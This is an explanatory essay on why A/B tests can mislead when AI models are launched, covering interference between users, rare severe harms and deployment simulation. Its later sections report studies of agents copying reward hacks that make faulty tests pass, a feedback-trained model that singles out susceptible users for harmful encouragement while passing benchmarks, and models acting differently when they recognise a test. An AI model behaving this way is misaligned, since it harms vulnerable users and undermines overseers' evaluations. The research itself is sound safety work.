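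When the company assigns users individually, the share of a user's contacts who have the new version averages about p in both groups, where p is the share of all users who have it. The average outcome is therefore a + b + cp in the treatment group and a + cp in the control group, so the test estimates the difference, b. A full launch raises that share from 0 to 1 for every user, so its effect is b + c.

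| Share of people with the new version | Treatment average | Control average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | a | – |
| 10% | a + 0.7 | a − 0.3 | +1 |
| 50% | a − 0.5 | a − 1.5 | +1 |
| Everyone | a − 2 | – | – |

The company measures a gain of one hour of free time, but the launch leaves everyone with two hours less. In the 50% test, even the treatment users have less free time than before it began, but they appear better off because the control users have lost more. Adding users to the test would make the company more confident in its estimate without correcting the error.

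The test gets the direction wrong only if c has the opposite sign to b and is larger in magnitude. When both have the same sign, the test gets the direction right but understates the size. With b = −1 and c = −3, the test would show a loss of one hour, but a launch would cause a loss of four. If the metric is a guardrail, the test may miss the harm because only a quarter of it shows up in the comparison.

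A company may also be able to notice the problem by comparing the control group with its own past. In the table, the control group loses 1.2 hours during a ramp-up from 10% to 50%, although its version stays the same. The company then has to rule out other explanations for the drop, such as a busy season at work.

### Interference on consumer platforms

On a social network, people see what other users post, so one user's version can affect users several connections away. *Design and analysis of experiments in networks* (Eckles, Karrer and Ugander, 2014) considers people who respond each day to what their friends did the day before. A user's behaviour depends on their friends' versions on the second day, on the versions of friends of friends on the third, and eventually perhaps on everyone's. In one of the paper's models, Bᵢⱼ is the effect of user j's version on user i. The effect of a full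 launch is the sum of all the Bᵢⱼ divided by the number of users, but an experiment that assigns versions to users individually measures only the Bᵢᵢ, the effects of people's own versions.

Online marketplaces provide better measurements of the bias. *Limiting Bias from Test-Control Interference in Online Marketplace Experiments* (Holtz and Aral, 2020) cites Blake and Coey's analysis of an eBay email campaign, in which a simple comparison of the treatment and control groups made the emails look about twice as effective as they were. If an email persuades someone to buy an item that a control user would otherwise have bought, the gap between the groups widens by two purchases, although eBay has sold nothing extra.

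*Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2025) measured the bias by comparing two kinds of experiment run side by side at Airbnb. In March 2019, Airbnb tested a higher platform fee on 2.6 million listings, sorted into clusters of similar properties. It assigned the fee listing by listing in a quarter of the clusters, and gave every listing in a cluster the same fee in the rest. The estimated loss from the higher fee was 0.345 bookings per listing with the first method and 0.277 with the second. About 20% of the first estimate, give or take roughly nine percentage points, was therefore interference. Guests could avoid a more expensive listing by booking a similar one with the old fee, which would be impossible if Airbnb raised the fee everywhere. The true bias is probably larger, since some guests still moved between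 clusters.

Interference can also push an estimate in two directions at once. In *The Design of A/B Tests in an Online Marketplace*, Wang discusses an eBay test that advised some sellers to set more realistic prices. Buyers could move from the control sellers to the cheaper treated ones, which would make the advice look more effective than it was. But control sellers who watched their competitors could cut their prices too, which would make the two groups look more alike.

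*Price Experimentation and Interference* (Dhaouadi, Johari and colleagues, 2023) uses a mathematical model of pricing to show that the bias can even reverse the sign of the measured effect. Suppose each product sells 100 units at $10 and would sell 95 if all prices rose to $11. Revenue per product would rise from $1,000 to $1,045. In a test that raises only some prices, buyers can switch to the products that still cost $10. If the treated products sell 88 units each and the control products 110, the company compares $968 with $1,100 and rejects a profitable change. In the model, a price rise that would reduce profits also shows a loss in the test, so the company doesn't make the opposite mistake. A firm that understands its market well enough to know the direction of the error can allow for it.

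Recommendation systems have a less visible form of interference, because they keep retraining on what users do. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) describes a video platform that ranks videos by predicting whether a user will finish each one and how long they will watch. The platform tests a new algorithm that gives more weight to watching time and so shows more long videos. Data from the treatment and control groups train the same prediction models, which now learn from more long videos than the old algorithm would have shown, so the predictions change for the control group too.

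Si simulated such tests with 1.28 million users each. The bias in watching time was about seven times the standard error that a company would calculate, so the confidence interval would almost never include the true effect. An A/A test, the usual check on a testing system, would not reveal this bias, because both arms run the same algorithm and produce the same kind of data, so neither contaminates the other. In Si's A/A simulations, the false alarm rate was between 4% and 7%, close to the intended 5%.

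### Randomising clusters of users

If the trouble is that connected people have different versions, the company can give them the same one. The method, which Ugander and colleagues call graph cluster randomisation, has four steps:

1. The company maps who affects whom, for example through friendships or messages.
2. It divides the map into clusters with many links inside them and few between them.
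3. It randomly assigns a version to each whole cluster.
4. It compares users whose surroundings resemble a full launch with users whose surroundings resemble no launch, and adjusts for how likely each user was to end up in either position.

For the fourth step, the company has to decide how many of a user's contacts must have the same version as the user, such as all of them or 80%. Suppose a user has ten contacts and the company requires all ten. If it assigns each person individually at equal odds, the chance that the user and all ten contacts get the new version is 1 in 2,048. If it assigns whole clusters instead, and the eleven people fall into two of them, the chance is 1 in 4.

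In practice, users also have contacts outside their own cluster. In the email example, if a share h of each user's contacts are in the user's own cluster, a simple comparison of the two groups gives b + ch. With h = 0.8, the company would measure −1.4 hours, which understates the true effect of −2 hours but still leads to the right decision. With h below a third, the harmful version would still appear better.

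Assigning users by cluster reduces statistical power, because people in the same cluster tend to resemble one another, so each adds less independent information. The standard formula multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of users in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With clusters of 1,000 people and a correlation of only 0.01, the factor is about 11, so a test that needed 25,600 users per arm would need about 281,000. In the Airbnb experiment, the standard errors imply that the clustered design needed two to three times as many listings for the same precision.

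Clustering can reduce bias but make an estimate less accurate overall. Holtz and Aral simulated price cuts on Airbnb listings around Miami and found that clustering reduced the bias by up to 62% but raised the root mean squared error, which combines bias and chance variation, by up to 75%. When the error rose, the estimate without clustering was usually closer to the truth.

Choosing the clusters also takes judgement. At eBay, Wang's team assigned versions to about 10,000 categories of merchandise instead of to sellers. With narrower categories, shoppers could have switched between an iPhone 8 in one group and an iPhone 8 Plus in another. Categories as broad as "Electronics" would have been too few to compare. Even so, DVDs and Blu-ray discs sold nearly twice as many items as the next category, so whichever arm received them looked better. Adjusting for each category's earlier sales cut the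 noise more than tenfold.

A company that doesn't know whether one user's version affects other users can give everyone in some clusters the same version and randomise individuals within the others, as Airbnb did, then check whether the two estimates differ. *Causal Inference under Network Interference Using a Mixture of Randomized Experiments* (2023) credits this design to Saveski and colleagues, who used it at LinkedIn, and extends it to correct for the bias that remains after clustering.

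### Switching everyone back and forth

In some markets, users can't be divided into clusters that don't affect each other. If a ride-hailing company gives new fares to some drivers in a city, those drivers may change where or when they work, which affects business for all the others. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) analyses an alternative that treats the whole city as one unit. The company divides the experiment into periods, such as the 336 hours in two weeks. At chosen times it randomly picks a version for the entire city, then it compares the periods under each version.

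At any moment everyone has the same version, so drivers with new fares don't compete with drivers on old ones. The main difficulty is carryover, the effect of one period's version on later periods. The effect of surge pricing on a ride-hailing platform usually fades within an hour or two. If it lasts two hours, an hour's data show the effect of a permanent change only when the previous two hours had the same version. If the company chooses the version at random every hour, that happens a quarter of the time. Choosing less often gives the company more usable hours but fewer independent choices, which makes its estimate less precise.

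By the rule from the previous section, the smallest detectable effect with 168 independent hours under each version would be 4/√168, or about 0.3 times the usual variation between hours. If the version changes at most once a day, each version gets only seven days, and the smallest detectable effect is about 1.5 times the variation between days. Adding more users doesn't help much, because a storm or a football match affects everyone in the city at once.

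Switchbacks work poorly for chatbots. Someone working on a report over several days would see the assistant's style and abilities keep changing. Holtz and colleagues raise a similar objection to using them at Airbnb, where guests often return over days or weeks before they book. A switchback also can't measure a harm that takes months to develop, because the company would have switched versions many times by then.

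### Separating the training data

When the arms interfere through a shared model, the company can freeze the model during the test or train a separate one for each arm. Si compared both options with ordinary pooled training and with a new method that lets two models share all the data. The table gives the results for watch time.

| Method | Bias | Typical chance variation | False alarms in A/A tests |
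|---|---|---|---|
| Both arms train one model | −0.059 | 0.009 | 7% |
| No retraining during the test | −0.047 | 0.008 | 6% |
| Each arm trains its own model | +0.008 | 0.042 | 65% |
| Two models, reweighted data | −0.005 | 0.012 | 9% |

Freezing removes the contamination, but it measures the new algorithm with a model that never adapts to it, whereas the model would adapt after a launch. Training separate models removes most of the bias, but the usual standard error is then too small. It treats each user as an independent observation, even though everyone in an arm depends on the same model and two models trained on different data differ by chance. For the share of short videos, this produced false alarms in 94% of the A/A tests. Each model also learns from only part of the data, so its recommendations are slightly worse.

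Si's own method trains another program to estimate, for each piece of data, the probability q that it came from the treatment arm. If a share p of users is in treatment, that piece gets the weight q/p in training the treatment model and (1 − q)/(1 − p) in training the control model. A long video that the new algorithm shows more often therefore counts for more in the treatment model, but both models learn from all the data. This method worked best overall, although it still gave false alarms in 45% of A/A tests that measured the share of short videos. It also requires two full training runs, which Si acknowledges is expensive for large models.

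### What connects the users of an AI assistant

Whether tests of AI assistants have the same problem depends on how one person's assistant can affect other people. The most obvious way is through shared work. If a new version writes code faster but makes it harder to review, programmers in the treatment group save time while reviewers in both groups lose it, so the company would measure the time saved but miss much of the time lost. This could happen in a test like Google's trial of a customised Gemini, where all the users worked for the same company.

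Users also compete for things that the assistant can't create more of, as buyers on eBay compete for stock. Suppose 100 people apply for ten interviews, and half of them use a new version of the assistant that writes better applications. If that half gets seven interviews and the other half gets three, the test shows that the new version raises the chance of an interview from 6% to 14%. After a full launch, there are still ten interviews for 100 people, so the average chance is 10%, as it was before the test.

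Both groups also share the same servers. A version that writes much longer answers may slow the service for everyone, and comparing the two groups' waiting times would then understate the delay that a full launch would cause.

If a company keeps its chatbot models fixed until a test ends, training loops matter less during the test than they would on a video platform. The contamination happens afterwards, when the company trains new models on conversations from the test. Meta, for example, trained new versions of its AI characters on conversations with the deployed one. If some of those conversations come from a test version that flatters people, the next model may learn to flatter too, even if the company rejected that version. OpenAI's router for GPT-5 is closer to Si's example because it learns continuously from live signals. If two arms of a test feed one router, each arm can change which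 model answers users in the other.

### Agents that copy other agents

AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, can influence one another much more directly. In Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, agents received programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer. They were not allowed to write code aimed at passing that test, and were supposed to report any problem they couldn't solve properly. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass by writing such code.

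Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then varied what they could see of other agents' work. When a shared record contained one teammate's cheat, marked as accepted, cheating rose from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% for a newer OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Marking cheats as rejected did not always prevent more cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

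Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far a cheat could spread. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that gave honest answers. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, the share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. When the honest agents gave warnings, it reached only 12%.

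The contrast between 44% and 2% probably overstates the effect of having a cheating neighbour. Only the agents next to the planted cheater were assigned a cheating neighbour, and agents seem to cheat much more on some problems than on others. On a second problem, all 3,055 submissions followed the rule, even though each network again had a planted cheater. The experiments that directly changed the shared record are better evidence that exposure causes cheating.

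Suppose a company gives a new coding agent to half of the developers who share a code repository. Agents on the old version cheat in 2% of tasks. The new version adds five percentage points, and if its cheats were throughout the repository, agents on both versions would cheat in another 30% of tasks. With half the developers on the new version, agents see half of that 30-point increase, so the rates are 22% in treatment and 17% in control. The test measures only the five-point difference, but a full launch would raise cheating from 2% to 37%. Testing each agent in an isolated workspace would also miss most of the increase. Vaid recommends that evaluations of frontier models let agents see other agents' graded work.

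How much of a behaviour spreads between agents depends on what they pass to each other. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the gap nearly disappeared (39% against 32%). A shared memory of short notes may therefore spread less of the behaviour than a shared code repository, at least for this kind of cheating.

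Vaid's experiments show that c can be very large when agents read each other's work, but they don't estimate c for the people who use those agents. The experiments had no human participants, used only programming tasks and relied mostly on one model. An agent can immediately reuse a working trick it finds in a file, whereas a person who reads a colleague's AI-written report doesn't take on the assistant's habits in the same way.

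### How far private conversations solve the problem

Most people use a chatbot alone, so there is good reason to expect little interference between users in many tests. In a private chat, the model produces much of what a person sees, whereas on a social network other users do. If someone asks about a rash, practises French or tries to understand a tax form, it hardly matters which version a stranger has. The no-interference assumption is probably close enough for tests of whether the model crashes, refuses reasonable requests or explains algebra clearly.

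But a private conversation can still affect other users. People use chatbots to write emails, job applications, code and reviews, which go to other people, some of whom are also in the test. The argument from privacy is therefore much weaker for workplace assistants and writing tools, and it fails for agents that share a repository. Companion chatbots fall somewhere in between. The conversations are private, but a user who spends more evenings with a chatbot has fewer for friends, some of whom may also be users.

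Interference also has to be small compared with the effect the company is measuring, which is often tiny. In the first section's example, the new model raised use by 0.06 days a week. If users whose contacts had the new model used the product 0.07 days a week less, or about one day less every 14 weeks, a full launch would reduce use. No user would notice a change of that size, and an ordinary A/B test would still show the gain.

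Companies that sell assistants to businesses have a fairly practical way to check whether one user's version affects others. Employees mostly work with colleagues, so each customer is a ready-made cluster. The AI company could give some customers one version for all their staff, randomise individual employees at others, and compare the two estimates. A few very large customers would dominate the result, as DVDs did at eBay, and the company would need enough customers to make up for the precision lost by randomising whole businesses. The comparison would also miss effects that cross from one business to another, such as longer emails to suppliers or more competition for the same contracts.

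## Rare but severe harms

The fifth premise in the argument from a good result to a safe launch is that a harm occurs often enough to be counted. A test will probably contain no case of a harm that affects one user in a million, and randomising whole businesses doesn't help a company find it.

Some rare harms could happen to anyone. For example, a model might state a dangerously wrong drug dose in one answer in ten million. Other harms are rare because few people are susceptible to them. A model that plays along with strange beliefs may be harmless to almost everyone but dangerous to somebody who is losing touch with reality. A company can look for wrong doses by checking more answers, but to find harm to susceptible people it has to look at them separately, because they are too few to noticeably change an average over all users.

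### What it means to find no cases

If each user independently has a chance p of suffering the harm during the test, the chance that none of n users suffers it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a test would come out this clean only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

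With a million users in the treatment group and no cases, the upper bound on the rate is three in a million. In September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* put the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion. The test result is therefore compatible with up to 3,600 cases among those users over a period as long as the test.

The true number could also be zero, since the rule gives only an upper limit. Drug companies apply it when a side effect never appears in their trials. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators also want them to use it for some side effects discovered only after a drug goes on sale, a practice that can make an effect look more common than it is.

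The rule assumes the company would have noticed any case. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If the company notices only one case in ten, the bound rises tenfold, to 36,000 cases.

If a harm does not appear in a treatment group of a million users, the rule of three puts the upper bound on average risk at three in a million, which sounds negligible. The bound is much higher for a small susceptible subgroup. If one user in a thousand is susceptible, the treatment group includes about a thousand such people, and the upper bound on their risk is 3/1,000, or about one in 333. Few people would accept that risk if they knew they were susceptible.

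### Detecting a rise in something that already happens

Mental health crises happen to users of every version, so a company can't expect to find no cases. It has to compare rates. For an outcome that affects a share p of users, the variance is p(1 − p). To detect a relative rise of r, the sample-size rule from the first section gives

n = 16p(1 − p)/(rp)² ≈ 16/(r²p)

users per arm. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Detecting a rise of a tenth in that rate takes about 2.3 million users per arm. At today's scale, 0.07% is 840,000 people, so the rise would mean 84,000 more.

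OpenAI has enough users to run a test of that size, which would involve 0.4% of them. If the new version raised the rate by a tenth, about 160 extra people in the treatment group would show such signs. But the method soon becomes impractical for rarer outcomes. Detecting a rise of a tenth requires about 1,600 cases in each arm, however rare the outcome. If an outcome affects one user in 100,000, that means 160 million users per arm.

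OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users write messages that suggest a crisis. When OpenAI published the estimate, ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, a figure that Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, attributes to the company's chief executive. At that size, 0.07% is about 560,000 people a week. The estimate doesn't count diagnoses or show that ChatGPT caused the crises. People with psychosis use chatbots too, and the announcement doesn't compare ChatGPT's users with similar people who don't use chatbots. OpenAI calls the analysis initial and warns that its estimates may change materially.

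A randomised test would give better evidence about cause, but the rate of troubling messages could still rise because the new model makes distressed people more willing to talk, which might be good for them.

Errors in detection make the comparison harder. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. If 0.07% of users are in crisis, and a detector flags 80% of them and 0.1% of everyone else, nearly two thirds of the people it flags are not in crisis. A 10% rise in the number of users in crisis would then increase the number of flagged users by less than 4%, and the test would need about 8 million users per arm to detect this.

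OpenAI therefore also tests its models on conversations it selects for their difficulty. On more than 1,000 such conversations about mental health, the October 2025 version of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version. A gap that wide is obvious even in a small sample. But these conversations are much harder than ordinary ones, so the scores don't show how many users will get a bad answer.

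### Harm concentrated in a few users

Suppose a new version improves the mood of 99.9% of users by 0.02 standard deviations and worsens the mood of the other 0.1% by half a standard deviation. The average effect is

0.999 × 0.02 − 0.001 × 0.5 ≈ +0.019.

The test shows an improvement, and as an estimate of the average it is correct.

The harm to the 0.1% lowers average mood by only 0.0005 standard deviations. Detecting a shift that small would take 64 million people per arm, even if nobody else's mood changed. If the company could identify the susceptible users and compare only them, it would need 64 per arm. It could find them among 64,000 ordinary users per arm, a thousandth of the number needed otherwise.

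It is hard to know which users to look at. The company has to identify susceptible users from information it had before the test, because a new model can change who seems susceptible. If it guesses at the relevant group by checking dozens of possibilities, it will get false alarms, as it would if it checked dozens of guardrail metrics.

People also face different risks because they ask for different things. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) borrows the idea of an operational profile from safety engineering. The profile gives the probability P(x) that a request is of type x. If the model fails dangerously on that type with probability f(x), the user's overall chance of a dangerous failure per request is

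Σ P(x) f(x).

For example, a model might mishandle one in 100,000 ordinary requests but one in 50 requests that involve paranoid beliefs. Someone who mentions such beliefs in half their requests then has a risk of about one in 100 per request, a thousand times higher than someone who never mentions them.

Training on user feedback can create this kind of unevenness. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to earn approval from users simulated by another model, which also rated the answers. In one setting, users discussed temptations such as drug use or violence with a therapy chatbot. Most users rewarded sound advice, but a few rewarded encouragement to give in.

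Even when only 2% of users were susceptible in this way, the model learned to identify them from their background descriptions. It encouraged them to do harmful things and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions usually implied that susceptible users were gullible or over-dependent, but the result was the same when they did not.

When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. In related experiments, Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety data to the training mix, making up as much as 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was.

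An A/B test on ratings would favour such a model. If the susceptible 2% of users approved of 80% of its answers instead of 40%, and nobody else's ratings changed, overall approval would rise by 0.8 percentage points. A company would need at most 62,500 independent ratings per arm to detect that gain.

The experiment shows that training can produce selective harm, but not how often deployed models behave this way. It involved no real people, and real users don't divide neatly into two types. Still, a chatbot that remembers past conversations has plenty of information about which users respond well to encouragement.

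### When a few cases do most of the damage

A harm can also be so severe that a handful of cases outweigh thousands of minor ones. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 does one unit of harm and one in 10 million does 100,000 units. The average harm per conversation is

(1/1,000) × 1 + (1/10,000,000) × 100,000 = 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.011.

Suppose a model causes an average of 0.011 units of harm per conversation, and 91% of that harm comes from severe cases that occur about once in ten million conversations. A test of a million conversations has a 90% chance of including no severe cases, and the company will then measure an average of about 0.001, one-eleventh of the true average. The confidence interval won't reveal the error, because the company calculates it from a sample that contains no severe cases. If the test includes one severe case, the measured average will be about 0.101, roughly nine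 times the true average.

Statisticians call a distribution like this fat-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but large enough to dominate the total. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo et al., 2020) studies what fat tails mean for companies looking for good ideas. In the paper's model, a firm divides a fixed number of users among tests of its ideas. Testing idea i on nᵢ users gives an estimate that is normally distributed around the idea's true value, with variance σ²/nᵢ. The firm then launches the ideas that seem worthwhile, and its payoff is the sum of their true values.

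If the best ideas are only moderately better than the rest, a small test is nearly worthless because it is too noisy to change the firm's decision, so the firm should run a few large tests. If a few ideas are enormously valuable, even a small test will reveal them, so the firm should test many ideas on fewer users each. Which case applies depends on whether the third moment of the distribution of idea values (the average of the cubed values) is finite.

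*A/B Testing*, an earlier draft by Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), analysed about 1,505 experiments at Bing and found tails so fat that the estimated variance was infinite. Bing's typical test had about 20 million users, and the draft concluded that the company would gain by running smaller tests of more ideas.

Part of this argument still works when rare ideas bring large losses. A small test reveals a change that breaks search for everyone as clearly as it reveals a brilliant one, and the firm doesn't launch it. This only works if the loss affects many of the people in the test. Azevedo and colleagues model fat tails across ideas, where one idea in a thousand is worth more than the rest combined. If an idea severely harms one user in 100,000, the fat tail is across the users of that idea. A small test of it will usually record no loss, so the test's estimate won't be normally distributed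 around the true value.

A company might have a million users available for testing and ten proposed changes, one of which severely harms one user in 100,000. If it tests that change on all the users, it will see about ten cases and almost certainly notice, but it can't test the other nine changes. If it divides the users equally among the ten changes, the harmful one gets 100,000 users, and there is a 37% chance that no case appears.

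The model also assumes that the firm is risk-neutral. That assumption is sensible for revenue but doesn't carry over to safety, and neither does the case for short tests. The model leaves out gains and losses during the test because those after a launch are much larger, so it doesn't count harm to people during the test.

### Replaying old conversations to a new model

A company can look for rare failures without exposing more users by running the new model on conversations that people have already had with an older one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this. (The lead author is the same Williams who studied simulated feedback.) Deployment simulation has five steps:

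1. The company takes a random sample of recent conversations, removes identifying details, and cuts each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next answer.
3. An automated audit searches the answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Grader models count how often each known kind occurs, and that rate becomes the forecast.
5. After the launch, the same graders measure the actual rate in real conversations.

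Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, including helping with violence, inventing search results and encouraging emotional dependence.

Models often recognise artificial tests and may behave differently as a result. Replaying conversations avoids this problem. A detector model classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

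Deployment simulation correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases (92%). The comparison method, which uses prompts that had caused failures before, was right in 7 (54%). These were only the cases in which both methods applied and the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Across all 27 cases, including those with smaller changes, deployment simulation was right in 20 and the comparison method in 16, which is encouraging but a much narrower lead.

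The researchers also compared their forecasts for GPT-5.4 with a simple baseline forecast that each rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. They fixed their forecasts after the launch but before looking at the results. Deployment simulation was more accurate than the baseline in 11 of 20 categories but not on average. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Those categories matter most for safety, although a company can't know in advance which they will be.

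The table shows some of the results, as cases per 100,000 answers.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Reinforcing delusional or manic beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

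The forecast for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something, was too low by a factor of 21. The forecast for emotional reliance, a more serious harm, was too low by a factor of three. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between their replay system and the live product. They estimate that without those differences, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5.

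The audit's ability to find misbehaviour that nobody has listed depends on the size of the sample. After GPT-5.4's launch, the researchers audited about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kinds of misbehaviour. They calculate with 95% confidence that this rules out any new kind occurring in more than 0.00286% of answers, or about one in 35,000. Misbehaviour at that rate would appear 20 times in the sample on average, with only about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times.

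The calculation assumes that there are at most ten new kinds of behaviour and that the audit always detects one that appears ten times or more. Little evidence supports the second assumption. In a retrospective check, the audit found calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, but that was only one behaviour, and a fairly common one. A replay of the same size could not improve on this threshold, and a behaviour just below it could still occur about 28,000 times in a billion answers. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations probably wouldn't appear in a replay of a million.

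A replay also stops after one answer, so it can't show a user and a model drawing each other further into a delusion. The researchers simulated more turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement in the forecasts. But their graders judged only the final answer, so those forecasts also covered only single answers.

Agents are harder to replay because their behaviour depends on files and online services that may have changed since. For internal coding work at OpenAI, the team had another model imitate the tools, with access to the original code and records of past tool responses. A detector then did no better than guessing at telling a real run from a simulated one. Outside researchers can replay public conversations instead, but the forecasts are less accurate. The team's forecasts from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average,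 compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

### Estimating outputs that never appeared

A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so one harmless answer to a question doesn't show that every answer to it will be harmless. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests. When the model gave only its most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful response. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful response.

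Sampling every question 10,000 times is expensive. Angell and colleagues instead alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, then correct for the change. If q(x) is the probability that the altered model gives answer x, p(x) is the probability that the original does, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k answers is

(1/k) Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ).

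Importance sampling estimates how often a model gives a rare harmful answer by sampling from an altered version that gives such answers more often, then correcting for the difference. If an answer is 100 times as likely from the altered model, it counts as a hundredth of a case. Angell and colleagues found that this method matched brute-force estimates with one-tenth to one-twentieth as many samples, and could measure probabilities of around one in 10,000 with 500 samples. However, they also found that innocent rewordings of a question could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so even a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the probability for another.

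Other methods search for the prompts most likely to cause trouble. Because failures follow patterns, *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) learns which inputs tend to cause them, samples mostly from those, and reweights the results to correct for the oversampling. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) estimates the probability of a rare event from a series of more common ones. If a tenth of prompts produce a long answer, a tenth of those produce a much longer one, and so on for four steps, the final probability is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. The paper uses artificially generated prompts, so its results are useful for comparing models but don't estimate how often users will see the behaviour.

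Anthropic researchers have tried to forecast failures from prompts that haven't caused any. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure each prompt's probability p of producing a harmful output and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share that score above ψ is roughly a straight line:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

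They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Suppose one prompt in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million (1 in 10^6) chance of a harmful output, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 (1 in 10^4) chance. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. On a straight line, it shrinks by the same factor each time prompts become ten times rarer, so one prompt in 10,000 should have a chance of at least one in 460, and one in 100,000 a chance of at least one in 60.

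Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had measured. For requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, and their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual result 86% of the time. They assumed that users would send the same kinds of prompts after launch as in the evaluation.

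That assumption can easily fail. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a dangerous kind of prompt that makes up one in a hundred million. An evaluation of a million prompts would probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred. If the model's scores on ordinary prompts carry no information about this kind, a line fitted to those scores cannot predict the failure. Schwarzer and Niekum also used the method on toxic prompts from WildChat to forecast the highest probability that an answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

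They propose training the model itself so that its rare failures follow the line. This reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments, a password-guarding game and a simple grid world. It is unknown whether this would work for the harms that worry AI companies.

Deployment simulation has a similar limitation because it relies on old conversations. People use a more capable model for things they never asked of the old one, and attackers will change their prompts to suit the new model.

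Neither replaying conversations nor extrapolating from them shows what happens to the person who reads the answer. The expected number of injuries is

(number of answers) × (chance that an answer is bad) × (chance that a bad answer injures someone).

These methods estimate the middle term. The last term can be close to zero for a curious reader and much higher for someone in a crisis, and it can't be estimated from model outputs. An A/B test with the right follow-up could estimate it, but only if enough people in the treatment group were harmed.

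## Limiting exposure and undoing a bad change

A larger treatment group makes rare injuries easier to detect but also exposes more people to them. A company can defend such a test only if the damage stays small, so the sixth premise is that few people get the new version and that the company can withdraw it before it does lasting damage. Software companies are good at both, but they gained their experience mostly with products where withdrawing the faulty version ended the harm, as when a video wouldn't play.

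### What a rollback restores

Suppose a small firm uses an AI assistant to pay its bills and advise the owner. A faulty update makes the assistant pay some invoices twice and praise the owner's risky plan to open a second shop. The AI company notices within a day and rolls back the update, restoring the previous version.

The rollback restores the software but doesn't undo what the software has already caused. The duplicate payments are now in other firms' bank accounts, and the owner has to ask for them back. The owner also still thinks the second shop is a good idea and may have signed a lease.

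Restoring an earlier model can be slow. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to bring back the earlier version of GPT-4o in April 2025. A rollback is also incomplete if the company has already trained another model on conversations with the faulty one.

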